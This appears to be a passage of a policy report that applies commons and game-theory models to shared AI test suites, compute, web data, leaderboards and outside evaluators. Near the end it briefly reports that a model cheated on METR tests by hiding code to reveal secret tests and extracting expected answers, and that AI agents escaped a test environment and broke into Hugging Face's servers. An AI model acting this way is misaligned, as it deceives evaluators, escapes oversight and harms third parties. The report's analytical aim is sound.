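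Doubling the fine to 5 halves the rate of checks to 10% but leaves free-riding at 20%, because the free-riding rate depends only on the auditor's costs and bonus. Doubling the bonus would halve free-riding. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between a solver and an auditor. An operator can avoid it by fixing the rate of checks in advance and using a lottery to choose which developers to check, so that auditors can't check less when fines go up.

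A large fine also raises the bribe a developer would pay for an auditor's silence. With a fine of 2.5, a developer caught free-riding would pay up to 2.5 to avoid a report, so to be deterred, the auditor must expect to lose at least that much by accepting. Punishing corrupt officials more heavily than those who bribe them may help, but *Bribe and Punishment* (Verma and Sengupta, 2015) finds that this can reduce bribery only slightly, depending on how people adapt.

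Enforcers may also break the rules themselves. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) reports that corrupt enforcement can sustain cooperation, but that small payments from cooperators to punishers can lead honest enforcement to replace corrupt enforcement and leave everyone better off. This supports having the five developers pay auditors from a common fund, because a developer that chose and paid its own auditor would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

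### A developer that can build its own suite

Suppose, as before, that one large developer gets 1.2 from each unit of test work and the other four get 0.325 each. The operator checks 20% of developers each quarter, which costs 0.08 per member. Any developer that leaves loses access to the suite.

Under the participation condition in Sigmund and colleagues' model, a developer will stay only if its payoff when everyone contributes, after paying for enforcement, exceeds what it could get outside. If all five contribute, the large developer gets 6 from the suite and is left with 4.92 after giving up 1 for its own work and paying the enforcement fee. If it leaves, it has to replace all five units itself.

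| Quarterly cost of an equally good private suite | Payoff outside | Largest extra burden it would accept to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5 | None: it leaves |

The large developer is the most able to leave, but at a cost of 5 it would lose a lot by doing so, because it gets four units of other developers' work for one of its own. The burden in the last column includes fines, delays and any ground lost in the race to build AI. If leaving raised the developer's chance of winning a prize of 1,000 by 0.4 percentage points a quarter, that would be worth 4, and the developer would leave even in the first row.

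The four small developers would then have a suite of only four units. Each would get 0.3 a quarter before paying for enforcement, down from 0.625, but would still save 0.675 by free-riding. This weakens the threat of losing access:

| | All five take part | Large developer has left |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer's payoff after the fee | 0.545 | 0.22 |
| Value of future access at a discount factor of 0.88 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
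| Expected loss from free-riding, with a one-in-five chance of a check | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gain from free-riding | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The threat of exclusion is enough to deter a small developer when all five take part, but not after the large one leaves. More frequent checks wouldn't solve the problem if the remaining four had to pay for them, because higher fees would make membership less valuable. If a regulator paid, checking each developer about 31% of the time would be enough. The four could also rely on conditional cooperation, but they would have to notice free-riding within two quarters.

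Offering the large developer better terms may therefore be worthwhile. If it could build its own suite for 1, waiving its fee of 0.08 would make it indifferent between staying and leaving, and a slightly larger concession would keep it. The small developers could give up about 0.34 a quarter in total before the threat of losing access stopped deterring them. If the large developer wanted more than that, the operator would need outside help, such as a regulator that accepted only the shared suite's results when deciding whether a model could be released.

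## Applying the results to shared compute

Many researchers and start-ups share computers, but the largest AI developers mostly don't. They train their models on clusters they own or rent from cloud companies, and public programmes offer too little compute to replace those clusters.

### Who uses the public machines

The UK, the US and the EU all run programmes that give away computing time. They usually measure it in GPU hours, meaning hours on one of the chips used to train AI models.

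| Programme | Who can apply | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Researchers in UK universities, companies and other organisations; one route is only for small and medium-sized companies | Up to 10,000 or 20,000 GPU hours on the smaller routes, and up to 1.4 million on a route that closed in July 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Researchers and educators at universities, non-profits and public bodies; start-ups and small businesses with federal grants | Twelve months' access |
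| EuroHPC AI Factories (Europe) | Companies, universities and public bodies in participating countries | Up to 50,000 GPU hours on the fast route, and more on the large-scale route |

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the British limits, and ALCF's *NAIRR Program* gives the American eligibility rule. That rule may change, because the NSF, which funds the programme, began turning the pilot into a permanent service in September 2026. According to EuroHPC JU, access in Europe is free, but users have to report on how they used it. The size limits come from EXCELLERAT.

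Even the largest British award would keep only about 160 chips running day and night for a year. One European competition offered up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists EU control as a condition for participating companies, which rules out the leading American and Chinese developers. In the American programme, some of the biggest companies are partners for researchers rather than recipients of compute. Government Executive (2026) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among them.

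Compute is scarce for smaller users. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that a British government fund received over 200 applications in three months, with requests totaling more than 67 million GPU hours. The main British machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips and could supply about 48 million hours a year if it ran nonstop.

Results about shared compute therefore apply most directly to start-ups and researchers. They would apply to the five large developers only if those developers set up their own pool, perhaps for testing each other's models.

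### Padded requests and idle processors

People who run a job on a shared machine usually have to say in advance how long it will take. If it runs over, the scheduler may stop it and the work is lost, so people ask for more time than they expect to need. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports this padding in accounts from the operators of several UK facilities and in most of its evidence on users, and treats it as a permanent feature of shared machines.

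Padding a compute request can be sensible. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a developer if it finishes, and it takes six hours 80% of the time and ten hours otherwise. A six-hour request gives the job an 80% chance of finishing, so the request is worth 8 on average. A ten-hour request guarantees that the job finishes. Longer requests are harder to fit into the schedule, but if the extra wait reduces the job's value by only 0.5, the ten-hour request is worth 9.5.

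The longer request leaves an average of 3.2 hours unused, so a charge of more than 0.47 per unused hour would stop developers from padding their requests. But one job in five would then be stopped unfinished after six hours of work, which is worse for the developer and wastes machine time. One alternative in Zachariadis and colleagues' model is to pause a job that exceeds its requested time and put it back in the queue, which would give developers less reason to pad.

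Zachariadis and colleagues argue that facilities charge for reserved capacity instead of actual use, and that this encourages users to reserve processors and leave them idle. Their argument seems backwards. A developer that reserves 100 processors for ten hours and keeps 60 of them busy now pays for 1,000 processor hours. If the facility charged only for use, the developer would pay for 600 and could hold the other 400 idle at no charge.

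A weakness of the present method is that the accounts don't distinguish idle reservations from real work. The study recommends that facilities keep their existing accounts and also publish the ratio of used to reserved capacity. This would address the problem better than a change in charging.

### Rules that reward using up hours

DiRAC, the UK computing service for theoretical physics and astronomy, gives its users credits that expire every quarter. It also reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. These rules stop projects from holding unused time that others could use.

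They also encourage waste. A project loses any credits it hasn't spent by the end of the quarter, so in the last week it may as well run a job of almost no value, even if another project urgently needs the machine. A project at 78% has a similar reason to run something pointless. On another British machine, Isambard 3, unused hours carry over each month until the project ends, according to Isambard. That probably means fewer rushes to use up hours, but a bigger one at the end of the project.

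A reward can also encourage projects to waste compute. Under one call for the UK's AI Research Resource, a project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask UKRI, the public research funder, for another 50% of its original allocation. A project that had used 88,000 of its 100,000 hours could run useless jobs for just over 2,000 hours and then ask for 50,000 more. UKRI requires that the project have enough time left to use the extra hours.

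A busy machine isn't necessarily doing the most useful work. In one of Zachariadis and colleagues' simulations, 500 jobs each had a deadline and a scientific value. A schedule made with full information finished all of them on time while using 61% of the machine. Ordinary scheduling rules used 82% but finished only about 340 jobs on time, losing about a third of the value. Some of that loss is unavoidable because no real operator has full information. Still, an operator that rewarded developers for keeping machines busy would favor the ordinary rules in this simulation, even though they produced less value.

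UKRI has a better incentive for reviewing applications. On the large route that closed in July, applicants had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) says that anyone who misses the deadline will have their own proposal rejected. Reviews are a public good among the applicants, and each would otherwise prefer to leave the work to the others. The penalty costs UKRI almost nothing. UKRI also arranges the reviews so that applicants can't improve their own ranking by marking down a rival, which removes one motive for punishing good proposals. The penalty applies only to missed deadlines, though, so an applicant could still submit a careless review.

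### Penalties through the queue

Most schedulers rank waiting jobs by a score that rises the longer a job has waited and falls the more its owner has recently used the machine. An operator can therefore penalise a developer by lowering its jobs' scores. Zachariadis and colleagues report that DiRAC and another UK service, IRIS, already take past use into account in this way. Older use counts for less and less, so the penalty wears off on its own.

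They recommend doing this across UK facilities, with graduated penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers who can't yet estimate what they need. This is close to what Ostrom found in long-lived commons. However, the study includes queue penalties in its theory but not in its simulations, so it doesn't show how much padding they would prevent.

A lower place in the queue also matters only when jobs are waiting. Zachariadis and colleagues replayed real jobs from Anvil, a machine at Purdue University in the US, in a simulation, because no UK facility could release suitable records in time. Only about a quarter of the simulated capacity was in use, and the average wait was between 2.3 and 5.3 minutes under every scheduling rule they tried. On an artificial busy workload, the average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival and 81 minutes when job size decided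 their priority.

The study describes the rules as nearly indistinguishable on the quiet machine, which is fair for average waits but less so for the worst-treated users. The researchers divided each job's total time, including the wait, by its running time. The gap between the highest and lowest account averages was 7 under the best rule and 50 under the worst. This measure makes delays to very short jobs look large, so the difference may amount to only a few minutes.

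On a busy cluster, losing priority could delay a developer's jobs by hours, but it would cause little delay on a quiet one. An operator whose cluster is usually quiet therefore needs some other penalty, such as a smaller allocation next quarter.

### Crowding on the fastest machines

Shared clusters often contain machines of different speeds, and everyone would like the fast ones. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models users who each divide their jobs among several servers to minimize their own average delay, the total time from submitting a job to getting the result. If a server can finish μ jobs an hour and λ arrive, the average delay is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

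Suppose many small users share a fast server that can finish 10 jobs an hour and a slow one that can finish 4, and 6 jobs arrive each hour. If every job goes to the fast server, the delay is 1/(10 − 6), or 0.25 hours. A job sent to the empty slow server would also take 0.25 hours, so nobody gains by switching.

| | Jobs per hour on the fast server | Jobs per hour on the slow server | Delay on the fast server | Delay on the slow server | Mean delay |
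|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish users | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 for anyone who tried it | 0.25 |
| Best split | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.323 | 0.222 |

The best split cuts the mean delay by 11%, but users on the slow server wait longer than they would on the fast one, so they would all switch back if they could. A charge on the fast server worth 0.119 hours of delay removes their reason to switch, because the delay plus any charge is then equivalent to 0.323 hours on either server.

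The right charge reflects the delay each user causes for others. An extra job adds λ/(μ − λ)² to everyone else's total delay. At the best split, this is 0.212 on the fast server and 0.094 on the slow one, so the charge for using the fast server is the difference, 0.118.

If the operator keeps the money, users are worse off, since each job costs them 0.323 instead of 0.25. The operator has to return it in a way that doesn't depend on which server they chose, such as an equal payment for every job. It could instead pay users 0.119 for each job they send to the slow server. This produces the same split and costs the operator only 0.107 an hour, because 15% of the jobs earn the reward. In the test-suite example, by contrast, the institution had to keep rewarding all five contributors. However, the reward might attract extra jobs to the cluster, while an unreturned charge would discourage them.

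### Five large users need a smaller charge

A large developer delays its own jobs when it crowds a server, so it already has some reason to spread them out. With the same two servers and six jobs an hour, Kishor and Niyogi's equations give these results:

| Who sends the jobs | Mean delay without a charge | Charge needed for the best split |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.222 | None |
| Five equal developers | 0.230 | 0.095 |
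| Many small users | 0.250 | 0.119 |

Five equal developers avoid most of the loss without any institution. If one of them had most of the jobs, it would need a smaller charge than the others, because it would bear more of the delay it caused.

The losses in Kishor and Niyogi's own two-user examples are smaller still, at 0.3% to 0.4%. Kishor and Niyogi also prove that the loss has no upper limit. In one case that follows from their proof, one server is 10,000 times faster than each of the other 99. With very many users and 99.5% of total capacity in use, selfish choices make the mean delay 29 times longer than necessary. A real cluster is unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that crowding can be serious when a few machines are far better than the rest.

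### A charge that follows the load

The charge also has to change with the number of jobs. For many small users and the same two servers:

| Jobs arriving per hour | Mean delay with selfish users | Mean delay with the best split | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | None |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.237 |
| 13 | 2.000 | 1.896 | 0.949 |

A fixed charge can lengthen delays when demand falls. If the operator set the charge at 0.237 for busy hours and kept it when only three jobs an hour were arriving, about 40% of the jobs would move to the slow server unnecessarily. The mean delay would be 0.218 hours, compared with 0.143 hours without a charge.

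Kishor and Niyogi's penalty avoids this problem, at least in the simplest case. It multiplies the delay on each server by a weight that is larger for faster servers. In the example, the right setting makes an hour of delay on the fast server count 58% more than an hour on the slow one. This gives the best split at every load in the table, because the penalty grows with the queue. The operator would need to know each server's speed but not how many jobs were coming.

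When servers run at three or more different speeds, the formula generally can't split the work exactly right. Kishor and Niyogi prove that the penalty moves work towards slower servers when users are identical, but they don't prove that the penalty helps when users differ. They also warn that too large a penalty moves too much work.

Another option is to let users bid. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang) describes a system in which each user divides a fixed budget among machines and gets a share of each machine in proportion to its bid. In simulations, selfish bidding achieved at least 90% of the greatest possible total value and shared it far more evenly than the allocation that maximizes the total. The main theoretical results assume equal budgets. An operator could meet that assumption by giving all five developers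 the same number of tokens, but if they bid with money, the richest could take most of the cluster.

### Credit for lending capacity

Developers with their own machines could also gain by pooling them, if they are busy at different times. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two clusters, one busy and one mostly idle. Sending each job to whichever cluster was likely to finish it first cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4. A more cautious rule, which moved a job only if the saving was clear and the other cluster had room, cut the wait to 9 minutes with far fewer transfers. The researchers favour caution because lending time could delay the lender's own users, but they didn't measure that harm.

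The owner of an idle cluster needs a reason to lend it. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies a pool in which lenders get priority later. In the paper's example, three developers, A, B and C, each contribute one unit of compute per round. A and B always want two units, while C wants nothing for two rounds and then six.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
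| Without a record of past lending: A and B each get | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Without a record of past lending: C gets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With credits: A and B each get | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| With credits: C gets | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without a record of past rounds, the pool divides each round's compute as equally as it can. C ends up with exactly what it would have had by keeping its machine to itself, so it has no reason to prefer either staying in the pool or leaving.

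With credits, C earns one credit for each unit the others borrow, so by the third round it has two credits, while A and B each owe one. A developer's fair share is its own contribution plus its credits or minus its debts, so in the third round C can claim three units and A and B can claim none.

Zahedi and Freeman call a scheme *credit fair* if a ledger of this kind can justify its allocations. The main conditions are:

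- lenders earn credits for compute that others really needed them to lend;
- the total number of credits never grows;
- developers without debts can always get back as much as they contribute, if they need it;
- nobody gets more than their fair share while someone else who wants more gets less than theirs.

A credit-fair scheme that wastes nothing also leaves every developer at least as well off as it would be alone. The operator doesn't have to supply anything extra for the rewards, because they come out of what the borrowers would otherwise have received.

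### Why honest reporting can't be guaranteed

The operator has to rely on developers to say how much they need. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no scheme that treats developers alike can be credit fair, waste nothing and make honesty the best policy in every case. The proof uses three developers that again contribute one unit each:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
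| A needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B needs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C needs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A gets if it is honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A gets if it claims to need nothing in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

If A is honest, it uses its own unit in the first round and B borrows C's. C then has a credit, so in the second round C gets two units and A gets one, which leaves everyone's balance at zero. A lends its unit to C in each of the next two rounds and enters the last round with two credits. But B has no debts and can insist on one unit, so A gets only two of the three it needs.

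If A lies, B borrows from both A and C in the first round. A and C then have identical records, so the scheme has to split the second round's compute equally between them. B is also deeper in debt and still owes 1 in the last round, when it can't insist on any compute, so A gets all three units. A gave up one unit in the first round and gained half a unit in the second and one in the fifth.

The conditions leave no choice about these amounts, so a cleverer scheme couldn't avoid the problem. A designer has to give something up:

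| Scheme | Honest reporting is always best | Wastes nothing | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own compute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal division with no memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| LendRecoup, Zahedi and Freeman's scheme | No | Yes | Yes |

Honesty seems the least harmful property to give up here. Under LendRecoup, a developer can't get more in the current round by lying, so a lie can only benefit it in later rounds. A had to predict everyone's needs four rounds ahead. If each round were a quarter, A would also need a discount factor above about 0.87 for the lie to be worth telling, and the developer with a factor of 0.88 would barely gain. The risk of lying is greater when rounds last minutes and developers know each other's training schedules.

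Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 users over 500 rounds of 15 minutes, with demands taken from 2011 records of a Google cluster. No user was worse off under LendRecoup than they would have been alone. Two existing schemes, which favour users who have received little so far, left about 36% of users worse off, although the worst loss was only around 4% on average. Those two schemes did better than LendRecoup on one measure of equality, but LendRecoup did much better than a pool with no memory. All the schemes delivered the same total amount of useful compute.

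### Which commons predictions hold

Unlike a fish stock, compute renews every hour however heavily people use it, which changes some of the predictions.

| Prediction from commons models | Does it hold for shared compute? |
|---|---|
| Selfish users crowd the best resource | Yes, when machines are busy |
| The loss grows with the number of users | Yes, for the same total load |
| Overuse can exhaust the resource | No, it only causes delay |
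| Penalties must stay high after a recovery | No, the charge should fall as the queue shortens |
| Repeated dealings can replace penalties | Often, because logs reveal overuse quickly |
| Rewards can bring in contributors | Yes, if lenders can rely on repayment |

The fourth row contradicts what Mandal and colleagues' model suggested for a cluster, because a queue has no stock that could run down again. The operator can keep the rule in place while letting the charge drop to almost nothing in quiet hours.

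But credits bring back some of the difficulties of a stock. In the honest version of the five-round example, A and B had claims to four units in the last round, but only three were available, because C owed more than it could repay at once. Claims can build up like this even though the machines never wear out. An operator could limit how much each developer borrows and take a deposit in case one leaves with debts.

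An hour today also counts the same as an hour next month in the ledger. That suits researchers with flexible deadlines, but a developer that lends 10,000 GPU hours to a rival just before a release may get every hour back and still lose the customers it was competing for. Large developers are therefore more likely to lend capacity for testing than for training.

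## Applying the results to shared data, tests and evaluators

The operator of a shared cluster controls the machines and logs who uses them. Developers also share data, tests and evaluators, over which nobody has that much control.

| Resource | Who is involved | What use takes away | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Developers, website owners and the people who write for the sites | Server capacity, and owners' willingness to allow copying | The site, unless a crawler disguises itself |
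| Tests and leaderboards | Developers, test makers and volunteers who rate answers | Secrecy, and the volunteers' time | Often nobody, if a developer trains on leaked questions |
| Evaluators | Developers, non-profit organisations and government institutes | Specialists' time | The evaluator, which may not be free to publish it |
| Safety findings | Developers and regulators | Nothing, though the finder may give up a lead | Usually only the developer that made the finding |

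### Web data

Copying a web page leaves it available to everyone else, but someone has to pay for the servers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, pays to host 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons alone. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download multimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Most of the increase came from crawlers, programs that copy pages and images automatically, often to train AI models.

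Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. Readers mostly request popular pages, which the Foundation stores in data centres near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. On these figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

Much of this load is avoidable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out that Wikipedia offers bulk downloads of its content, so nobody needs to crawl it page by page. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that crawlers also visit its bug tracker and code review site. Crawling everything is easier for a developer than checking what a site offers, but the site has to pay for the extra traffic.

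AI companies may also be doing Wikipedia a slower kind of damage. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) quotes a complaint from the Foundation's staff that AI companies rarely credit their sources, and that such credit is how new volunteers find Wikipedia. In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI summaries. If fewer readers become editors, the supply of new text will shrink, but only after years. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players cooperated less when the damage from free-riding was delayed.

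Website owners can use a robots.txt file to list which crawlers may visit which pages, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets in *Consent in Crisis*. Between 2023 and 2024, owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, one of the largest of these datasets, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

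These figures measure what owners asked for, which may differ from what developers stopped taking. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. TollBit, a company that sells crawlers access to websites, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures imply that most requests complied.

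A robots.txt ban penalizes the wrong developers, because only those who obey it lose access to the page. It may even help those who ignore it, since data that rivals lack is worth more in a race.

Technical blocking is closer to a real penalty. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers per page requested. A month later it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round blocks. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. A small website is unlikely to be able to settle who is responsible in such a case if a company of Cloudflare's size can't.

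A developer has more reason to pay for access when it can't get similar data elsewhere. Suppose access to a site is worth 1 a quarter and costs 0.5. A developer that crawls in disguise saves 0.5, but there is a one-in-five chance that the site notices and shuts it out for good. At a discount factor of 0.88, paid access in later quarters is worth 3.7 after the fee, so the expected loss is 0.73 and the developer does better to pay. Now suppose it could get 0.3 a quarter from old copies or other sites. It would then lose only 1.5 if shut out, the expected loss would drop to 0.29, and it would do better to crawl in disguise. New and frequently updated material should therefore be easier to sell than an archive that developers copied years ago.

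Some large developers do pay. *Mining the commons* describes the Wikimedia Foundation's deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, among others. The deals look like overdue cost recovery, but the article argues that they also come close to enclosure, the fencing off of common land by landowners. That criticism is weaker because the content remains free for others to read and copy. The Foundation has also planned separate tiers for high-volume scraping, according to Constellation Research's *AI’s insatiable demand for data is crushing Wikimedia’s infrastructure*. Such tiers could make the charge rise with overuse, as Kareva and colleagues recommend for penalties.

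Commons models correctly predict the overuse, and they explain why owners with something to withhold can get developers to pay. The effect of payment on overuse is less certain. A developer could buy a fast feed of new articles and still crawl the rest of the site, and nobody has published a comparison of the same companies' crawler traffic before and after they agreed to pay.

### Test sets and leaderboards

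Test makers can deal with leaked questions by writing new ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new questions to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop.

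This result is milder than the total loss one might expect once a test has leaked. It may not carry over to harder tests, where only experts can write replacements and a developer gains more from a high score. A drop in scores also can't show whether a developer trained on the questions deliberately or picked them up while crawling the web, so a fine for contamination would punish carelessness as well as cheating.

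AI models can also obtain secret answers themselves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts used in a test can affect how much a model cheats. Banning developers from training on secret questions wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, so the test maker also has to secure the computer that runs the test.

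Leaderboards have a different problem. On Chatbot Arena, volunteers enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Volunteers have limited time, so more votes on one developer's models leave fewer for other developers' models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reports that an undisclosed policy let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. The most it found from one provider was 27 private versions, and an earlier version of the paper identified that provider as Meta.

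Reporting the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score high by chance. The margins of error published for the Arena imply a standard error of roughly 10 points.

| Versions tested privately | Average boost from luck | Chance of outranking an equally good rival that tests one version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 67% |
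| 5 | 12 points | 83% |
| 10 | 15 points | 91% |
| 27 | 20 points | 96% |

If the rival also tests 27 versions, the chance goes back to 50%. Both developers then use 27 times as many votes and neither gains an advantage, which is the same dilemma as crowding a cluster. The table overstates the lasting benefit, because a lucky model's score should fall as people keep voting after its release.

Access to data was also unequal. The paper estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar prompts. An AI model judged the answers, so human voters might not have preferred them as strongly.

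Arena's *Our response* denies that large companies get preferential treatment. It says that any provider may submit as many public and private versions as capacity allows, and that larger companies naturally submit more. It also argues that the paper treats differences within the margin of error as meaningful. Even if the reply is right about fairness, letting every provider test without limit doesn't remove the incentive to use up votes. Capping private versions or publishing the score of every version tested would remove it.

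The researchers behind the paper had an interest in the outcome because some of them had submitted their own models. In a passage Willison quotes, they describe asking the Arena in November 2024 why one of these models was getting few comparisons. They believe their questions helped prompt a policy, published that December, committing the Arena to sample models consistently. They later saw signs that sampling was still uneven.

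Publicity had a clearer effect in April 2025. Meta had promoted its Llama 4 model with the second-place score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. After users noticed, the Arena published sample comparisons, changed its rules and tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd. This penalty took very little effort to impose and was probably severe, because a high rank is useful only if customers believe it.

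The operator has incentives of its own, however. The Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to developers, including some that it ranks. It depends on both their business and the public's trust, and readers can't tell from the published rankings which it would put first if the two conflicted.

### Evaluators' time and access

Outside evaluators can examine only a few developers closely at once. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Doing the same at five developers simultaneously would take 30 people. Developers can also limit the time available for testing by setting their own release dates. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that in 2025 METR had less time to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for an earlier model.

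Evaluators need developers' permission as well as staff. Developers in the US have mostly granted that permission voluntarily, including to the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. It named METR, Apollo and both government bodies among the organisations it worked with. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would follow a voluntary presidential order on government review before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

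Outside evaluators' access widened after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Anthropic later pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised something similar on September 12. At the end of September, six companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it set no fines.

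Altman's promise looks like conditional cooperation, since it followed Anthropic's. But both companies were under public pressure after the Hugging Face incident, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would have matched Anthropic without that pressure.

The access that followed was narrower. Nobody had defined the promise, so it was easy to comply with only part of it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another research group, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there was no standard for such work yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and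 that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House commitment and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Recent assessments show what terms developers will accept. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

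| Assessment | What the developer could hold back | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Any non-public information; a company could also leave without anyone being told | METR noted redactions only if they were highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, including most of the evidence METR found most informative | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
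| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Which confirmations OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions |

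The right to leave silently is the most damaging of these terms. Suppose any company that learns it has a serious problem leaves before publication. Every published assessment would then be reassuring, however many companies had problems. If the evaluator could name the companies that left, readers could treat leaving as a warning. The four companies in METR's report all stayed long enough to approve what it could disclose about them, but under these terms readers couldn't have known whether a fifth had dropped out.

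Repeated dealings usually discourage free-riding, but here they can make the evaluator more cautious. Suppose continued access is worth 1 a quarter to an evaluator, or 7.3 over later quarters at a discount factor of 0.88. If publishing an unflattering finding is worth 1, the evaluator would lose more than it gained if publication reduced the chance of continued access by more than about 14 percentage points. METR acknowledges this pressure, saying that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

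Money is a smaller problem. METR is funded by donations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although the pilot covers computing costs. But OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, as long as the delay has a fixed limit.

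Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms, because a developer couldn't then get easier terms by switching evaluators. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It also has a safeguard against redactions, since its full report will go to an independent safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

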